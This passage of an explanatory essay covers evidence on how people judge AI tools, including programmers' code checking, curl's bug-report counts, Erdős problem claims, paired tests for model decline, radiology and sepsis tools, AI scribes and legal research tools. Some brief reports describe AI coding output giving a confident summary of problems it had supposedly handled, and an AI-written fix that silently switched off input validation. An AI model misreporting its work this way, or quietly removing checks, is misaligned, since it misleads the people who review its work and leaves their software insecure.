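A more careful belief based on the trial is that people overestimate how much AI helps them. When a forum user called wunan pointed to estimates by Anthropic's researchers that Claude Opus 4.5 made them two to three times as fast, someone replied, citing METR's trial as a reason not to believe the estimates. The trial is a good reason to doubt such estimates, but it can't show how large the error is for other people and newer tools. METR said in its May 2026 survey report that its own trial of 16 developers was the only study it knew of that had both asked and measured the same people on the same question.

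### How carefully do programmers check AI's code?

Programmers who misjudge how much checking an AI tool needs will also misjudge how much time it saves. Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, surveyed 116 people in Bangladesh, mostly software engineers, about their use of AI coding tools. Of these, 25.0% said they read every line of AI-written code thoroughly before running it, 44.8% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30.2% skimmed it or ran it straight away. To check whether code worked, 73.3% ran it and looked at the output, while 26.7% used automated tests of individual parts.

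Almost everyone surveyed (99.1%) had at least once accepted AI-written code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. This could happen even if such bugs were rare. A programmer who accepts 500 pieces of code, each with a 1% chance of a subtle bug, has a 99.3% chance of accepting at least one bug. The survey also didn't compare AI-written code with code that people wrote by hand. A more informative result is that people who said they read code carefully also reported accepting buggy code less often (a correlation of −0.53). Careful reading may prevent bugs, although Latif and colleagues point out that generally conscientious people might do better on both measures.

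About half of the people with eight or more years of programming experience said they read every line thoroughly, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven years.

The researchers also watched 14 other developers build a small application and then asked them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written or deliberately read the important code quickly found the part they needed, while several who hadn't couldn't find it. Two others had typed hardly any of the code but navigated it easily because their teams' shared instructions had made the agent use a familiar structure.

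Developers sometimes accept code that they don't trust or haven't read closely. One participant kept doubtful code because discarding it would waste the tokens used to generate it, and planned to fix any bugs later. This developer already knew the code might be wrong, so better calibration alone wouldn't have led to more checking. In the survey, a respondent described approving a change after only skimming it because the model's output included a confident summary of the problems it had supposedly handled.

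Security flaws are particularly easy to miss because insecure code often runs normally. Perry and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, gave some participants an assistant based on an early OpenAI coding model. These participants wrote less secure code than those without the assistant, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. The model is now several generations old, so the result doesn't show how secure AI-written code is today. Latif and colleagues didn't measure security, but one of their respondents described a similar problem with newer tools, where an AI-written fix silently switched off the checks on users' input.

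### How many tasks would someone have to time?

A programmer could run a small version of METR's trial by forecasting how long each task will take and then flipping a coin to decide whether to use AI. The main difficulty is that task times vary so much that detecting a small effect requires many tasks. Lijo estimates that METR's trial, with 246 tasks, could reliably detect only an effect of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks.

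If one programmer's task times vary as much as those in the trial, even after allowing for the forecasts, the programmer would need to time about 26 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting that AI halves the time. Detecting a 20% saving would take about 250 tasks, and by then the programmer would probably be using a different model. The programmer would also need to record errors that appear later and the time colleagues spend on review, because otherwise careless checking would look like time saved.

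## How do communities test and correct their beliefs?

One programmer can rarely complete enough tasks to test a belief about AI, but a community can share the work and keep a common count. The maintainers of curl, a free program that transfers data over networks, have done this with reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, wrote in *ignore the slop* in October 2026 that many users still believe AI tools flood the project with invented reports. His own complaints had helped spread that belief, which was fair in 2025 but no longer true by the spring of 2026.

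### How curl counted false reports

In April 2019, curl started a bug bounty, which paid people who found security vulnerabilities about $500 for a minor flaw and almost $5,000 for a serious one. By October 2024, the project had received 477 reports (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*). Its security team confirmed 73 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities and 92 (19%) as ordinary bugs, and rejected 311 (65%) as neither. Most reports were therefore wrong even before AI-written ones became common.

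In 2025 the curl team received more and more reports fabricated by language models. *Open Source Security in spite of AI* (Stenberg, 2026) describes one that blamed a nonexistent function and included an invented record of the crash. In a May 2025 post recorded by Willison (2025), Stenberg wrote that curl had not yet received a single valid report made with AI's help. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that by early July, about 20% of the year's submissions were "AI slop" and only about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities.

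Recognisable slop explains only part of that fall. If 20% of reports were worthless and the other 80% were as good as before, about 12% of all reports would still have been genuine. Stenberg also complained of "human slop", bad reports that the team suspected but couldn't show were AI-written. By February 2026 he put slop at 30% to 70% of submissions and said the exact rate was hard to assess. The confirmed rate is a better measure because the team can decide whether a report is right without guessing who wrote it.

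Even so, the 5% figure comes from few cases. At about two reports a week, curl would have received roughly 54 by early July, about three of them genuine. If the true rate had still been 15%, the chance of three or fewer genuine reports would have been about 3%. The decline was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Stenberg ended the bounty on 1 February 2026 and moved reporting from HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, to GitHub. He soon regretted the move, partly because GitHub gave the team no way to publish rejected reports or label them for statistics, as he explained in *curl security moves again* (Stenberg, 2026). On 1 March, curl returned to HackerOne, still without paying for reports.

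On 22 April, Stenberg (2026) wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* that slop was no longer a problem, although almost every report now involved AI.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Ordinary bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to October 2024 | 477 in total | 15% | 19% |
| January to early July 2025 | About two a week | About 5% | Not given |
| Spring 2026 | About double the 2025 rate | 15–16% | About 43% (average for much of 2026) |

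If the confirmed rate stayed near 15%, almost 60% of reports in 2026 identified a real problem of some kind, compared with about 35% in the years up to 2024. Reports made with AI were right more often than the mostly human reports before them. By November 2026, curl had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities that year. It had confirmed 78 in the first six years of the bounty, according to a tally Stenberg posted as bagder.

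These percentages are base rates, unlike the number of complaints on a forum, because the team assessed every report it accepted for review and counted the wrong ones as well as the right ones.

The figures cover only the reports people chose to submit, and a researcher may throw away many of a model's findings before submitting one. The team also changed its standard in the autumn of 2026, when it began treating more unlikely problems as ordinary bugs, so the confirmed rate could fall without the reports getting worse.

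The complaint that AI reports exaggerate has held up better. In May 2026, Stenberg received a scan of curl by Anthropic's model Mythos that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team agreed with one, called one an ordinary bug and rejected three. In November, an Anthropic scanning service sent 45 more claims. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs and one was completely wrong. Following the advice in that last report would have created the flaw it described. Across both scans, 43 of 50 claims identified real problems, but only six were vulnerabilities.

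### Did ending payment change who reported?

The slop disappeared within weeks of the last payment, so the end of the bounty is an obvious explanation. A reporter who spent a minute asking a chatbot for a flaw had little to lose, and even a 1% chance of winning $500 is worth $5 on average. Stenberg had suggested in July 2025 that dropping the reward would deter such people, and the number of reports fell in February 2026.

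This has some support from other companies' paid programmes, which were still receiving many bad reports in the month when curl's reports improved. Submissions to Bugcrowd, a platform that runs such programmes, more than quadrupled over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false or of low quality, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*.

But losing bad reporters can't by itself produce more good reports. If a project receives 100 reports, five of them genuine, and 67 of the bad ones disappear, the confirmed rate rises to 15% without any increase in genuine reports. At curl, the number of reports doubled while the confirmed rate about tripled, so the number of genuine reports rose about sixfold.

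Accurate AI-assisted reports had also begun to arrive while curl was still paying for reports. The first came in August 2025 from Big Sleep, a Google team that uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities. In September, the security researcher Joshua Rogers sent Stenberg a long list of possible problems found with several AI tools. Stenberg called the findings "truly awesome", according to Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. The curl team checked 809 findings from two such tools, and about 15% led to fixes, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 17 October 2025. That figure isn't comparable with the confirmed rate, because most of the fixes were for ordinary bugs rather than vulnerabilities.

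Slop kept arriving for a while after the payments ended. Stenberg mentioned in his *Daniel's week* email of 12 February 2026 that some had already reached the new inbox. He had warned in 2025 that money might not be the only motive, because many reporters seemed to think they were helping.

Other projects saw the same change, and curl's payments can't have affected who reported to them. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), Willy Tarreau, a developer who follows reports to the Linux kernel's security list, said the list had received two or three a week about two years earlier. That rose to about ten a week, and AI slop accounted for the increase. From the start of 2026, the list received between five and ten a day. He said most of these new reports were correct. Willison (2026) also records the kernel maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman describing an equally sudden switch.

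Stenberg asked other maintainers on the social network Mastodon whether they had noticed the trend, and people from 27 other projects, including Firefox, Python and Wireshark, said they had. Their replies show that the change happened well beyond curl, but not how common it was, because maintainers with nothing to report had less reason to answer.

HackerOne's own filters are a less likely cause. Lee (2026) writes in *Navigating the AI Wave* that the platform began its response between April and June, after curl's reports had improved. In Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, Stenberg said that HackerOne had done "basically nothing new" that would explain the change and that the tools had got better. When someone on another site asked what curl had changed, he replied under the username bagder that it had changed nothing.

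The curl project stopped paying for reports and changed platforms twice just as the tools were improving, so its records can't separate the effects of these changes. Better tools are the most likely reason for the extra genuine reports, while the end of payment may have helped to remove the invented ones. The skill of the people using the tools also mattered, since in the autumn of 2025 Rogers was sending accurate findings while others were still submitting slop. A project that kept paying throughout and published the same counts would provide a better test.

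### The belief that outlasted the slop

Some people who had heard the complaints never saw the correct figures. Stenberg (2026) announced in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a single curl release in October 2026 was due to fix 22 vulnerabilities. By then, accurate reports had become the team's main burden. Earlier in the year, when more than one report was arriving each day, Stenberg was spending almost all his time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

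The curl team stopped accepting vulnerability reports throughout July so its members could rest. Pinggy's *curl's Summer of Bliss* (2026), a post on a software company's blog, said curl had closed its inbox "to fight AI slop" and that under 5% of reports were genuine. That figure was close to the one Stenberg had given a year earlier, but by the time of the break, the share of reports confirmed as genuine had been about three times as high for months.

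A reader could easily have missed the change, because the curl project was still complaining about AI reports, but for a different reason. The reason matters to anyone deciding how to handle the reports. If most are invented, a maintainer can reasonably ignore them, and Stenberg says that many people who object to AI advise him to do so. But ignoring accurate reports would leave known flaws in software that billions of devices use.

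Stenberg's own verdict on one AI tool also needed updating. After the Mythos scan in May, he concluded that the hype around the model was "primarily marketing", because he saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools. He allowed that it might do better on other software. In September, an Anthropic employee using the company's new scanning service reported one of curl's worst vulnerabilities in a long time. Anthropic may have used a different model for that scan, so Stenberg could have been right about the earlier one. Five findings in one program were too few to say much about what such tools could do.

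### What happened with the Erdős problems

Mathematicians corrected a false claim about AI faster, partly because Thomas Bloom, who kept the relevant record, saw the claim. In 2023 Bloom began collecting the mathematical problems posed by Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, on a public website, and where Erdős had been unclear, Bloom worked out the most sensible version of the problem (Quanta Magazine, 2026). The site lists 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress.

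In October 2025 the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten Erdős problems "listed as open" and made progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts this sequence and quotes Bloom, whose site had listed the problems as open, calling the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved the problems. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025), Bloom said that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't personally know of a paper with a solution.

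Weil deleted the post. Bloom could correct its claim quickly because he knew what his label meant and other people could read the papers GPT-5 had found. Finding those papers was still useful because mathematicians no longer had to spend time on problems someone had already solved.

The correction left open whether AI could solve problems that nobody had solved before. The mathematician Terence Tao set up a public wiki where he and others record AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. Its entries distinguish new solutions from old ones that AI has rediscovered. AI solved problem 728 more or less by itself, after feedback on a first attempt, and nobody found the same result in earlier papers. For problem 897, however, an essentially identical solution turned up in the literature.

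The wiki warns that people seldom report failed attempts, so a success rate can't be calculated from the results it lists. Suppose someone tries a model on 650 unsolved problems and it solves ten, a success rate of about 1.5%. If they publish all ten solutions but only two of the failures, a reader who counts the entries will calculate a rate of 83%. The problems also vary greatly in difficulty, and some have stayed open mainly because few people have tried them.

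Epoch AI has since created a benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, to make this informal use of the problems more rigorous. A benchmark can supply the missing base rate if its operators choose the problems beforehand and publish every result.

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be the same distance apart (The Washington Post, *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, 2026). Bloom's correction is still right about the ten problems, but anyone who concluded from it that AI can only look up existing proofs now has an outdated belief.

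### How many tasks a sound test needs

A claim that a model has got worse is about how often it succeeds, so testing it takes many tasks. Suppose a model's success rate falls from 80% to 75%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about 1,090 tasks per version if each version gets a different random set. If both versions get the same tasks and their results differ on 10% of them, about 310 tasks are enough.

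The saving comes from removing differences between tasks. In both designs, the number of tasks needed is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / d²,

where d is the fall in the success rate, here 0.05, and V measures how much the comparison varies from task to task. With separate sets of tasks, one version might get harder tasks by chance, and V is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.3475. With the same tasks, V is the share of tasks on which the results differ minus d², or 0.10 − 0.0025 = 0.0975. If the results differed on 20% of tasks instead of 10%, the test would need about 620 tasks.

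In *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) describe this kind of paired test, which they developed at Amazon by adapting a method the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. Companies often make models cheaper to run, for example by storing their numbers less precisely, and need to know whether the answers have got worse as a result.

The tester runs both versions on the same tasks and marks each answer right or wrong. Suppose there are 200 tasks, with these results:

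| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 145 | 15 |
| Old version wrong | 5 | 35 |

The old version got 80% of the 200 tasks right and the new one 75%. The tester ignores the 180 tasks on which the versions had the same result and looks only at the other 20, which the researchers call flips. If neither version is better, each flip is equally likely to favour either one, like a coin toss. The old version got 15 of those 20 right. The chance of at least 15 heads in 20 tosses is about 2%, so this is fairly good evidence of a decline.

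Someone who saw only the totals, and treated them as coming from separate sets of tasks, would calculate that chance produces a fall this large about 12% of the time, and would probably dismiss the fall. Kübler and colleagues warn that in a typical case where the model gets half the tasks right and 10% of results flip, the common mistake of assuming separate sets of tasks can make the uncertainty look about 2.2 times as large as it is.

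The one-sided test checks only for a fall in the score, so it needs somewhat fewer tasks than a test for a change in either direction. In the example of a fall from 80% to 75% with 10% flips, it needs about 250 tasks instead of 310. The tester has to choose it before seeing the results. Choosing it after noticing that the score fell will produce more false alarms than the stated 5%.

Kübler and colleagues tried the test on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, after making part of its calculations less precise. Accuracy fell by 0.79% across several benchmarks, and the probability of such strong evidence arising by chance was about 1 in 59,000. They also found that the test could detect a fall of just 0.3%. A private user is unlikely to match that, because if 10% of answers flipped between right and wrong, reliably detecting a fall of 0.3 points would take almost 69,000 tasks.

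A model's answers can flip even when nobody has changed the model. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the hardware, the software and which other requests they process at the same time, and these small errors can change the answer. Kübler and colleagues point out that the direction of the flips matters more than their number, which other researchers had proposed using as a sign of decline.

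Variation between runs helps explain some complaints that a model has got worse. Suppose 10% of results change between two runs of an unchanged model, half from right to wrong and half from wrong to right. If 1,000 users each repeat a task from last week, about 50 will see the model fail where it succeeded before, and about 50 will see the opposite. Everyone in the first group can post a genuine before-and-after example, while those in the second have less reason to post.

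The test can also save money, because tasks that hardly ever flip don't help detect a change and can be left out. Kübler and colleagues found a way to drop almost half of the large benchmark MMLU-Pro while keeping most of the flips. The remaining tasks work well for comparing two versions, but their average score no longer shows how reliable the model is on ordinary work.

### What public trackers can detect

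Some users build trackers, which regularly run the same tests on a hosted model and publish the scores. A tracker can record a drop in scores on a particular date, before anyone has complained. It can also spread a false alarm, as BridgeMind did in April 2026 by comparing Claude's scores on two different sets of tasks.

In a 2023 study, rerunning fixed tests revealed a change in how GPT-4 formatted its code. But a fixed test can mislead if every question has the same answer, as in the first version of the study's prime number test.

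The number of tasks a tracker runs limits how quickly it can detect a change. Suppose it runs 50 tasks a day and five results (10%) differ from a baseline run. Even if all five are worse, a split that uneven would occur by chance 6.25% of the time (two-sided) if the model hadn't changed, which doesn't meet the usual 5% threshold. With 50 new tasks each day, all with baseline results, the tracker would need about six days to reliably detect a five-point fall, and more than 17 days (about 870 tasks) to detect a three-point fall. The instruction that later tests linked to a 3% drop in Claude's scores was in use for only four days.

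A tracker that runs the same 50 tasks every day can show whether the model has changed on those tasks. But a week of its results isn't equivalent to results from 350 different tasks, because an oddity in one task affects the results every day.

Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If each daily test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in 30 days is 79%. The operator can use a stricter threshold or repeat a suspicious result on new tasks before announcing it, but readers who see only a screenshot of the worst day can't do either.

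A tracker's ability to detect faults also depends on how it reaches the model. One that sent requests straight to the company's API would have missed the Claude Code faults of 2026, because they were in the harness. One that used Claude Code at its default settings could have detected the lower effort level, but would have missed the deletion error unless some of its sessions sat idle for more than an hour.

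Detecting a slow decline requires a fixed reference point. In 2026, Stenberg built a tracker that rebuilds curl every 20 minutes and measures its speed. He set a fixed threshold for each test, which he calls a "stake", so that a gradual slowdown would show up even if no single change looked important. A tracker of AI models that compares each day only with the day before can miss this kind of decline. If a model's success rate fell by 0.2 points a day, no daily comparison would look unusual, but after 50 days the rate would be ten points lower.

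### What correction depends on

The curl maintainers replaced an impression with a rate by counting every case. They had to assess each report anyway. Most communities have no such reason to record successes, so someone has to decide to count them. For example, a law firm could list every research question it gives a model and mark each answer right or wrong after a lawyer has checked it.

A count is much more useful with a record of the model version, harness, settings and date behind it. Stenberg says reporters rarely mention which AI tool or model they used, and that the team doesn't really care, because it only needs to know whether the flaw is real. So although curl's figures show that AI-assisted reports improved in the spring of 2026, they don't show which model or harness improved them, which someone choosing a security tool would want to know.

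Reproducible examples let other people check a claim without trusting the person who made it. AI once made this harder, when reports included invented crashes. Stenberg now finds that AI-assisted reports often include a working demonstration of the flaw. Producing one used to be among the hardest parts of a researcher's job. Tarreau described different people reporting the same kernel bug, possibly using slightly different tools. If they found it independently, their reports are stronger evidence than one claim repeated by several people on a forum.

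Someone still has to run the demonstration and decide what it shows, and the time to do this is often the scarcest resource. In 2025, each report to curl took three or four people between half an hour and three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 person-hours. At that rate, seven reports a week would take about 10 to 84 person-hours. Stenberg spent some of his evenings getting accurate figures.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has required people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them. Anyone can now argue against a verdict, and curl's team will reconsider if the argument is convincing. This provides a check on the team, which has an interest in closing reports quickly. Public reporting also gives attackers earlier notice of unfixed flaws, so curl still handles the most serious reports in private.

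HackerOne now uses AI agents for some of the checking. Lee says they handle almost half of all reports, including spam, duplicates and other clear cases, and are at least as accurate on these as human analysts. If a researcher comments on a report that an agent has closed, a person reviews it. But an inexperienced researcher may accept a wrong rejection without commenting, and HackerOne would then count a real flaw as a false report. People would need to recheck a random sample of the closed reports to find out how often this happens.

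## How do mistaken beliefs affect adoption in medicine, law and safety engineering?

Few professions count errors as carefully as the curl project does, so people often decide from experience and hearsay how far to rely on a new tool. They can make two kinds of mistake, which Parasuraman and Riley named in a 1997 paper on how people work with automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, so that people stop watching for its failures or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing automation that could have helped.

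Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on what makes people trust machines. People rely on direct experience, but also on reputation and gossip, especially before they have used a system themselves. In one experiment cited in the review, false alarms made people slower to respond to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted this effect. False hearsay can therefore change how people respond to a machine, though the experiment measured response times rather than accidents.

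Besides calibration, Lee and See consider what they call resolution. When someone has poor resolution, a large difference in ability between systems makes only a small difference to their trust. A profession could be right about a tool on average while its members have little idea how well it works for each of them.

People who trust automation may still monitor it carefully. Lee and See cite a study in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of automation failures, compared with 18.7% for other participants. People may also not use a system they trust, for example because they lack the time.

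### When is checking worth the cost?

Suppose it costs $50 to check an AI model's output and $2,000 to put right an error that nobody caught. If checking always finds the error, it is worthwhile when

2,000 × p > 50,

where p is the share of outputs that contain an error. The break-even point is 2.5%. For 1,000 outputs, the costs are:

| True error rate | Check everything | Check nothing |
|---|---|---|
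| 1% | $50,000 | $20,000 |
| 6% | $50,000 | $120,000 |

A firm that believes the tool's error rate is 1% will skip the checks. If the true rate is 6%, skipping them costs the firm an extra $70,000. A firm that believes the rate is 6% when it is actually 1% will spend $30,000 more on checks than they save. If it gives up the tool, it will also lose whatever the tool would have saved.

A mistaken belief about a model's error rate matters only when it puts people on the wrong side of the break-even point, the rate above which checking every output is worthwhile. If checking is worthwhile at both 4% and 6%, a firm that believes the rate is 4% when it is really 6% will still make the right decision and check everything. People easily end up on the wrong side when failures are rare and they have seen only a few outputs.

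The break-even error rate also depends on how many errors the checks catch. If they catch only half, it rises to 5%, and checking at a 6% error rate saves just $10 per output. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) lists misjudging the value of the automated or manual option, and failing to realise that both are available, as causes of misuse and disuse. People may also skip worthwhile checks because someone else bears the risk, as when a doctor saves time but a patient could be harmed.

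### How radiologists handled unexplained results

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, watched 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital form more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months. Each department used a different AI tool to analyse images, and none explained its results. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the tool's.

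In all three departments, the tool disagreed with the radiologist in most of the cases the researchers observed. What happened next differed:

| Department | Tool's output | Usual response to a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | Circles around possible nodules | Examine the area again, and often revise the diagnosis |
| Breast cancer | Shapes marking suspicious tissue | Look briefly, then dismiss the result |
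| Bone age in children | An age in years and months | Look at the same X-ray again, and rarely change the estimate |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on each marked area, changed the contrast, scrolled through neighbouring images and compared it with older scans. One checked three nodules that he had missed and the tool had marked, then rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. This took extra time, but the radiologists thought it worthwhile. Another said that "every now and then it picks up something real", which made her want to keep consulting it.

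That is an anecdotal reason for trusting a tool. The breast radiologists' distrust also came from experience. After years of looking at marks they judged to be harmless tissue, they concluded that the tool added work without helping. They evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, at less than three minutes each, so they had little time to investigate every disagreement with the tool.

Neither general attitudes to AI nor the tools' published results explain the difference. All three departments were positive about new technology. Research had found that both cancer tools detected cancer about as well as radiologists, and that the bone age tool agreed with radiologists on whether a child's development was normal in over 95% of cases. The hospital's head of AI research thought that users would accept unexplained results if they knew a tool performed well, but most of the radiologists didn't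 behave that way.

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that radiologists were more willing to investigate a result if the tool could reduce their uncertainty, if they had enough time and if they had other evidence to consult. The lung radiologists could examine a detailed three-dimensional scan, while those judging bone age had a single X-ray and a textbook of standard images.

The study can't establish that the breast radiologists' behaviour was disuse, because the researchers had no long-term records of patients' health and couldn't tell whether ignoring the tool led to worse treatment. In one case, a radiologist recalled a patient for more tests because of an area that the tool hadn't marked, and a colleague later judged the area benign. The patient might have avoided those tests if the first radiologist had trusted the tool, but routinely trusting it could also have led radiologists to miss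 cancers. The study connects radiologists' opinions of a tool to how they used it, but any effect on patients has to be inferred.

### Why clinicians trusted a sepsis alarm that was often wrong

Clinicians at another American hospital came to trust a system called TREWS even though most of its alarms were false. TREWS monitors patients' records for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that damages organs. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 doctors and seven nurses who had used the system for at least six months.

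Many of these clinicians used TREWS because a colleague or department head had endorsed it, or because they had seen how its developers tested it. They also learned from watching how it responded to different patients. One doctor wanted to know whether the patients in the tests resembled the doctor's own, which is worth asking about any reliability figure because a system can do well in one hospital and badly in another.

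Across five hospitals, TREWS detected 82% of sepsis cases, and 38% of the alerts that clinicians evaluated turned out to be sepsis. This was a clear improvement on the clinicians' old alarm, which followed simple rules and kept repeating its alerts. At other hospitals, fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar rules had sepsis. The clinicians were therefore judging TREWS partly by comparison with the old alarm.

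Several design choices also made the false alarms easier to tolerate. TREWS waited for a sign of organ dysfunction before raising an alert, so a doctor could verify it at the bedside. Clinicians could dismiss an alert or pause it until they had more information. They treated the system as a "second pair of eyes" and made the final decision themselves.

Some of them thought the device checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits, as the old alarm did, when it had learned patterns of risk from past patients. Like the valve theory of thermostats, this mistaken belief didn't stop people from using the device sensibly. But the same belief could cause harm if, for example, a doctor dismissed an alert because no single measurement looked abnormal.

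The interviews probably overstate how common trust was, because people who had given up on TREWS would not have qualified for them. Some participants worried that colleagues would let the tool decide and stop assessing patients. One claimed to have seen this happen, but Henry and colleagues did not measure how often it happened or whether it harmed anyone.

### Do AI scribes save doctors time?

An AI scribe records a conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the medical note. The technology has spread quickly and attracted more than $1 billion of investment in 2025, according to O'Reilly (2025), in *How much can ambient AI scribes help cut doctor burnout?*. Users often praise it. In *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, a group of cardiologists write that a scribe shifted their attention back to the patient and cut documentation time by about 30% per visit in their first evaluation.

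The cardiologists' testimonial is better than most because they also report their AI scribe's mistakes. It turned pantoprazole, a stomach medicine, into the Dutch word for "plant care", and nebivolol, a heart medicine, into a statement that the patient was having no fun. More dangerously, one draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy, advice outside a cardiologist's role.

*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to use one of two AI scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX Copilot, or to keep working as usual. Over two months, doctors with Nabla reduced the time they spent writing notes by 9.5% compared with the control group (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%). For DAX, the reduction was 1.7%, which chance could explain. Doctors nevertheless reported that the two products performed similarly.

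The trial and the testimonial may conflict less than they seem. Doctors with Nabla used it in only 29.5% of visits. If it saved no time on the others, and notes for both kinds of visit normally take equally long, the 9.5% overall saving implies a saving of about 32% on visits with Nabla (9.5/29.5). That is close to the cardiologists' figure, although the confidence interval runs from about 6% to 58%. A doctor could therefore be right that a scribe saves about 30% of documentation time on the visits where they use it, even though the hospital would not see that saving across all visits. The same calculation for DAX gives only about 5%.

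Doctors' own estimates of how much time an AI scribe saves them are a poor guide to who benefits. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared survey answers from doctors at the University of California, San Francisco, with computer records of the time they spent on notes. Of 252 doctors, 86.5% thought the scribe had reduced their documentation time. Among all 310 doctors in the study, average time did fall, from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per scheduled hour. But the study found no overall association between how much time a doctor had saved and how much they thought they had saved.

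According to the study's statistical model, a doctor whose documentation time hadn't changed had a 31% chance of saying that the scribe "significantly" reduced it. For a doctor who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour, the chance was 43%, and the uncertainty ranges of the two estimates overlap. In Lee and See's terms, these doctors had poor resolution. They probably answered this way because a scribe spares them the effort of remembering the conversation, which can feel like saving time. The programmers in METR's first trial made a different mistake by thinking AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

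A hospital may ask doctors with scribes to see more patients. If it chooses the doctors who report the biggest time savings, it may burden people who have no extra time. The study found that doctors who were slow at documentation before they had scribes gained the most.

The fall from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes was also measured without a comparison group. It amounts to about 39 minutes per eight scheduled hours. A larger study, which compared doctors who adopted scribes with doctors who didn't, found a difference of 16 minutes per eight hours, according to HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026). Differences between the hospitals could account for some of the gap between the two results, and documentation time may also have been falling for reasons unrelated to scribes.

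At the other extreme, *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* reports a reduction of 69.1% in simulated consultations. Doctors in a simulation use the scribe in every visit assigned to it, whereas doctors in real practice leave it off for some or most of their patients.

| Source | Comparison | Change in documentation time |
|---|---|---|
| *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* | Simulated visits with and without a scribe | −69.1% |
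| *Transforming Cardiology with AI* | The clinic's own first evaluation | About −30% per visit |
| *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* | The same doctors before and after | −22% |
| *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* | Random assignment | −9.5% (Nabla), −1.7% (DAX) |

The evidence that scribes make doctors' work less exhausting is somewhat stronger. A widely reported study, *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days. It compared the same clinicians before and after, so enthusiasm for a new tool could explain part of the change. But doctors with either scribe in the randomised trial also reported a lighter workload, although the researchers said this needed confirmation in larger trials. In a second randomised trial, with 66 practitioners over 24 weeks, burnout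 fell by 20% and time spent on notes fell by an average of 21 minutes, according to Rethinking Clinical Trials' *Grand Rounds January 30, 2026* (2026).

Rebecca Mishuris, senior author on the larger comparison study, said that the modest reductions in documentation time were unlikely to fully explain the changes in burnout (Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*). Doctors who say that a scribe has improved their work may therefore be right even if they are wrong about how much time it saves.

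Measures of time and burnout don't show whether the notes are right. Researchers from the Veterans Health Administration compared notes by 11 AI tools with notes by 18 clinicians on the same five standard cases. The AI notes scored up to 23 points lower on a 50-point scale, according to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026). UW Medicine (2026) reports that they did especially badly on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness. Doctors are supposed to correct these drafts, so the scores don't show the quality of the final notes in patients' records.

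A doctor who believes that an AI scribe is accurate may sign its notes without reading them closely. Doctors in the randomised trial said they "occasionally" saw clinically significant inaccuracies, and they reported one mild adverse event. It is plausible that doctors who overrate a scribe check its notes less and that their patients come to more harm, but none of these studies tested either possibility.

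### What lawyers believed about invented cases

Vendors gave lawyers a more specific reason to trust AI tools when they told lawyers that the main problem, invented court cases, was solved. By 2023, lawyers knew that chatbots could invent cases. Companies then began to sell research tools that search real legal documents before answering. Casetext advertised its tool as eliminating hallucinations, and LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations.

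*Hallucination-Free?*, a 2024 study by Magesh, Surani and colleagues from Stanford and Yale, tested AI legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters on more than 200 legal questions. Each tool hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, which was less often than GPT-4 without a legal database.

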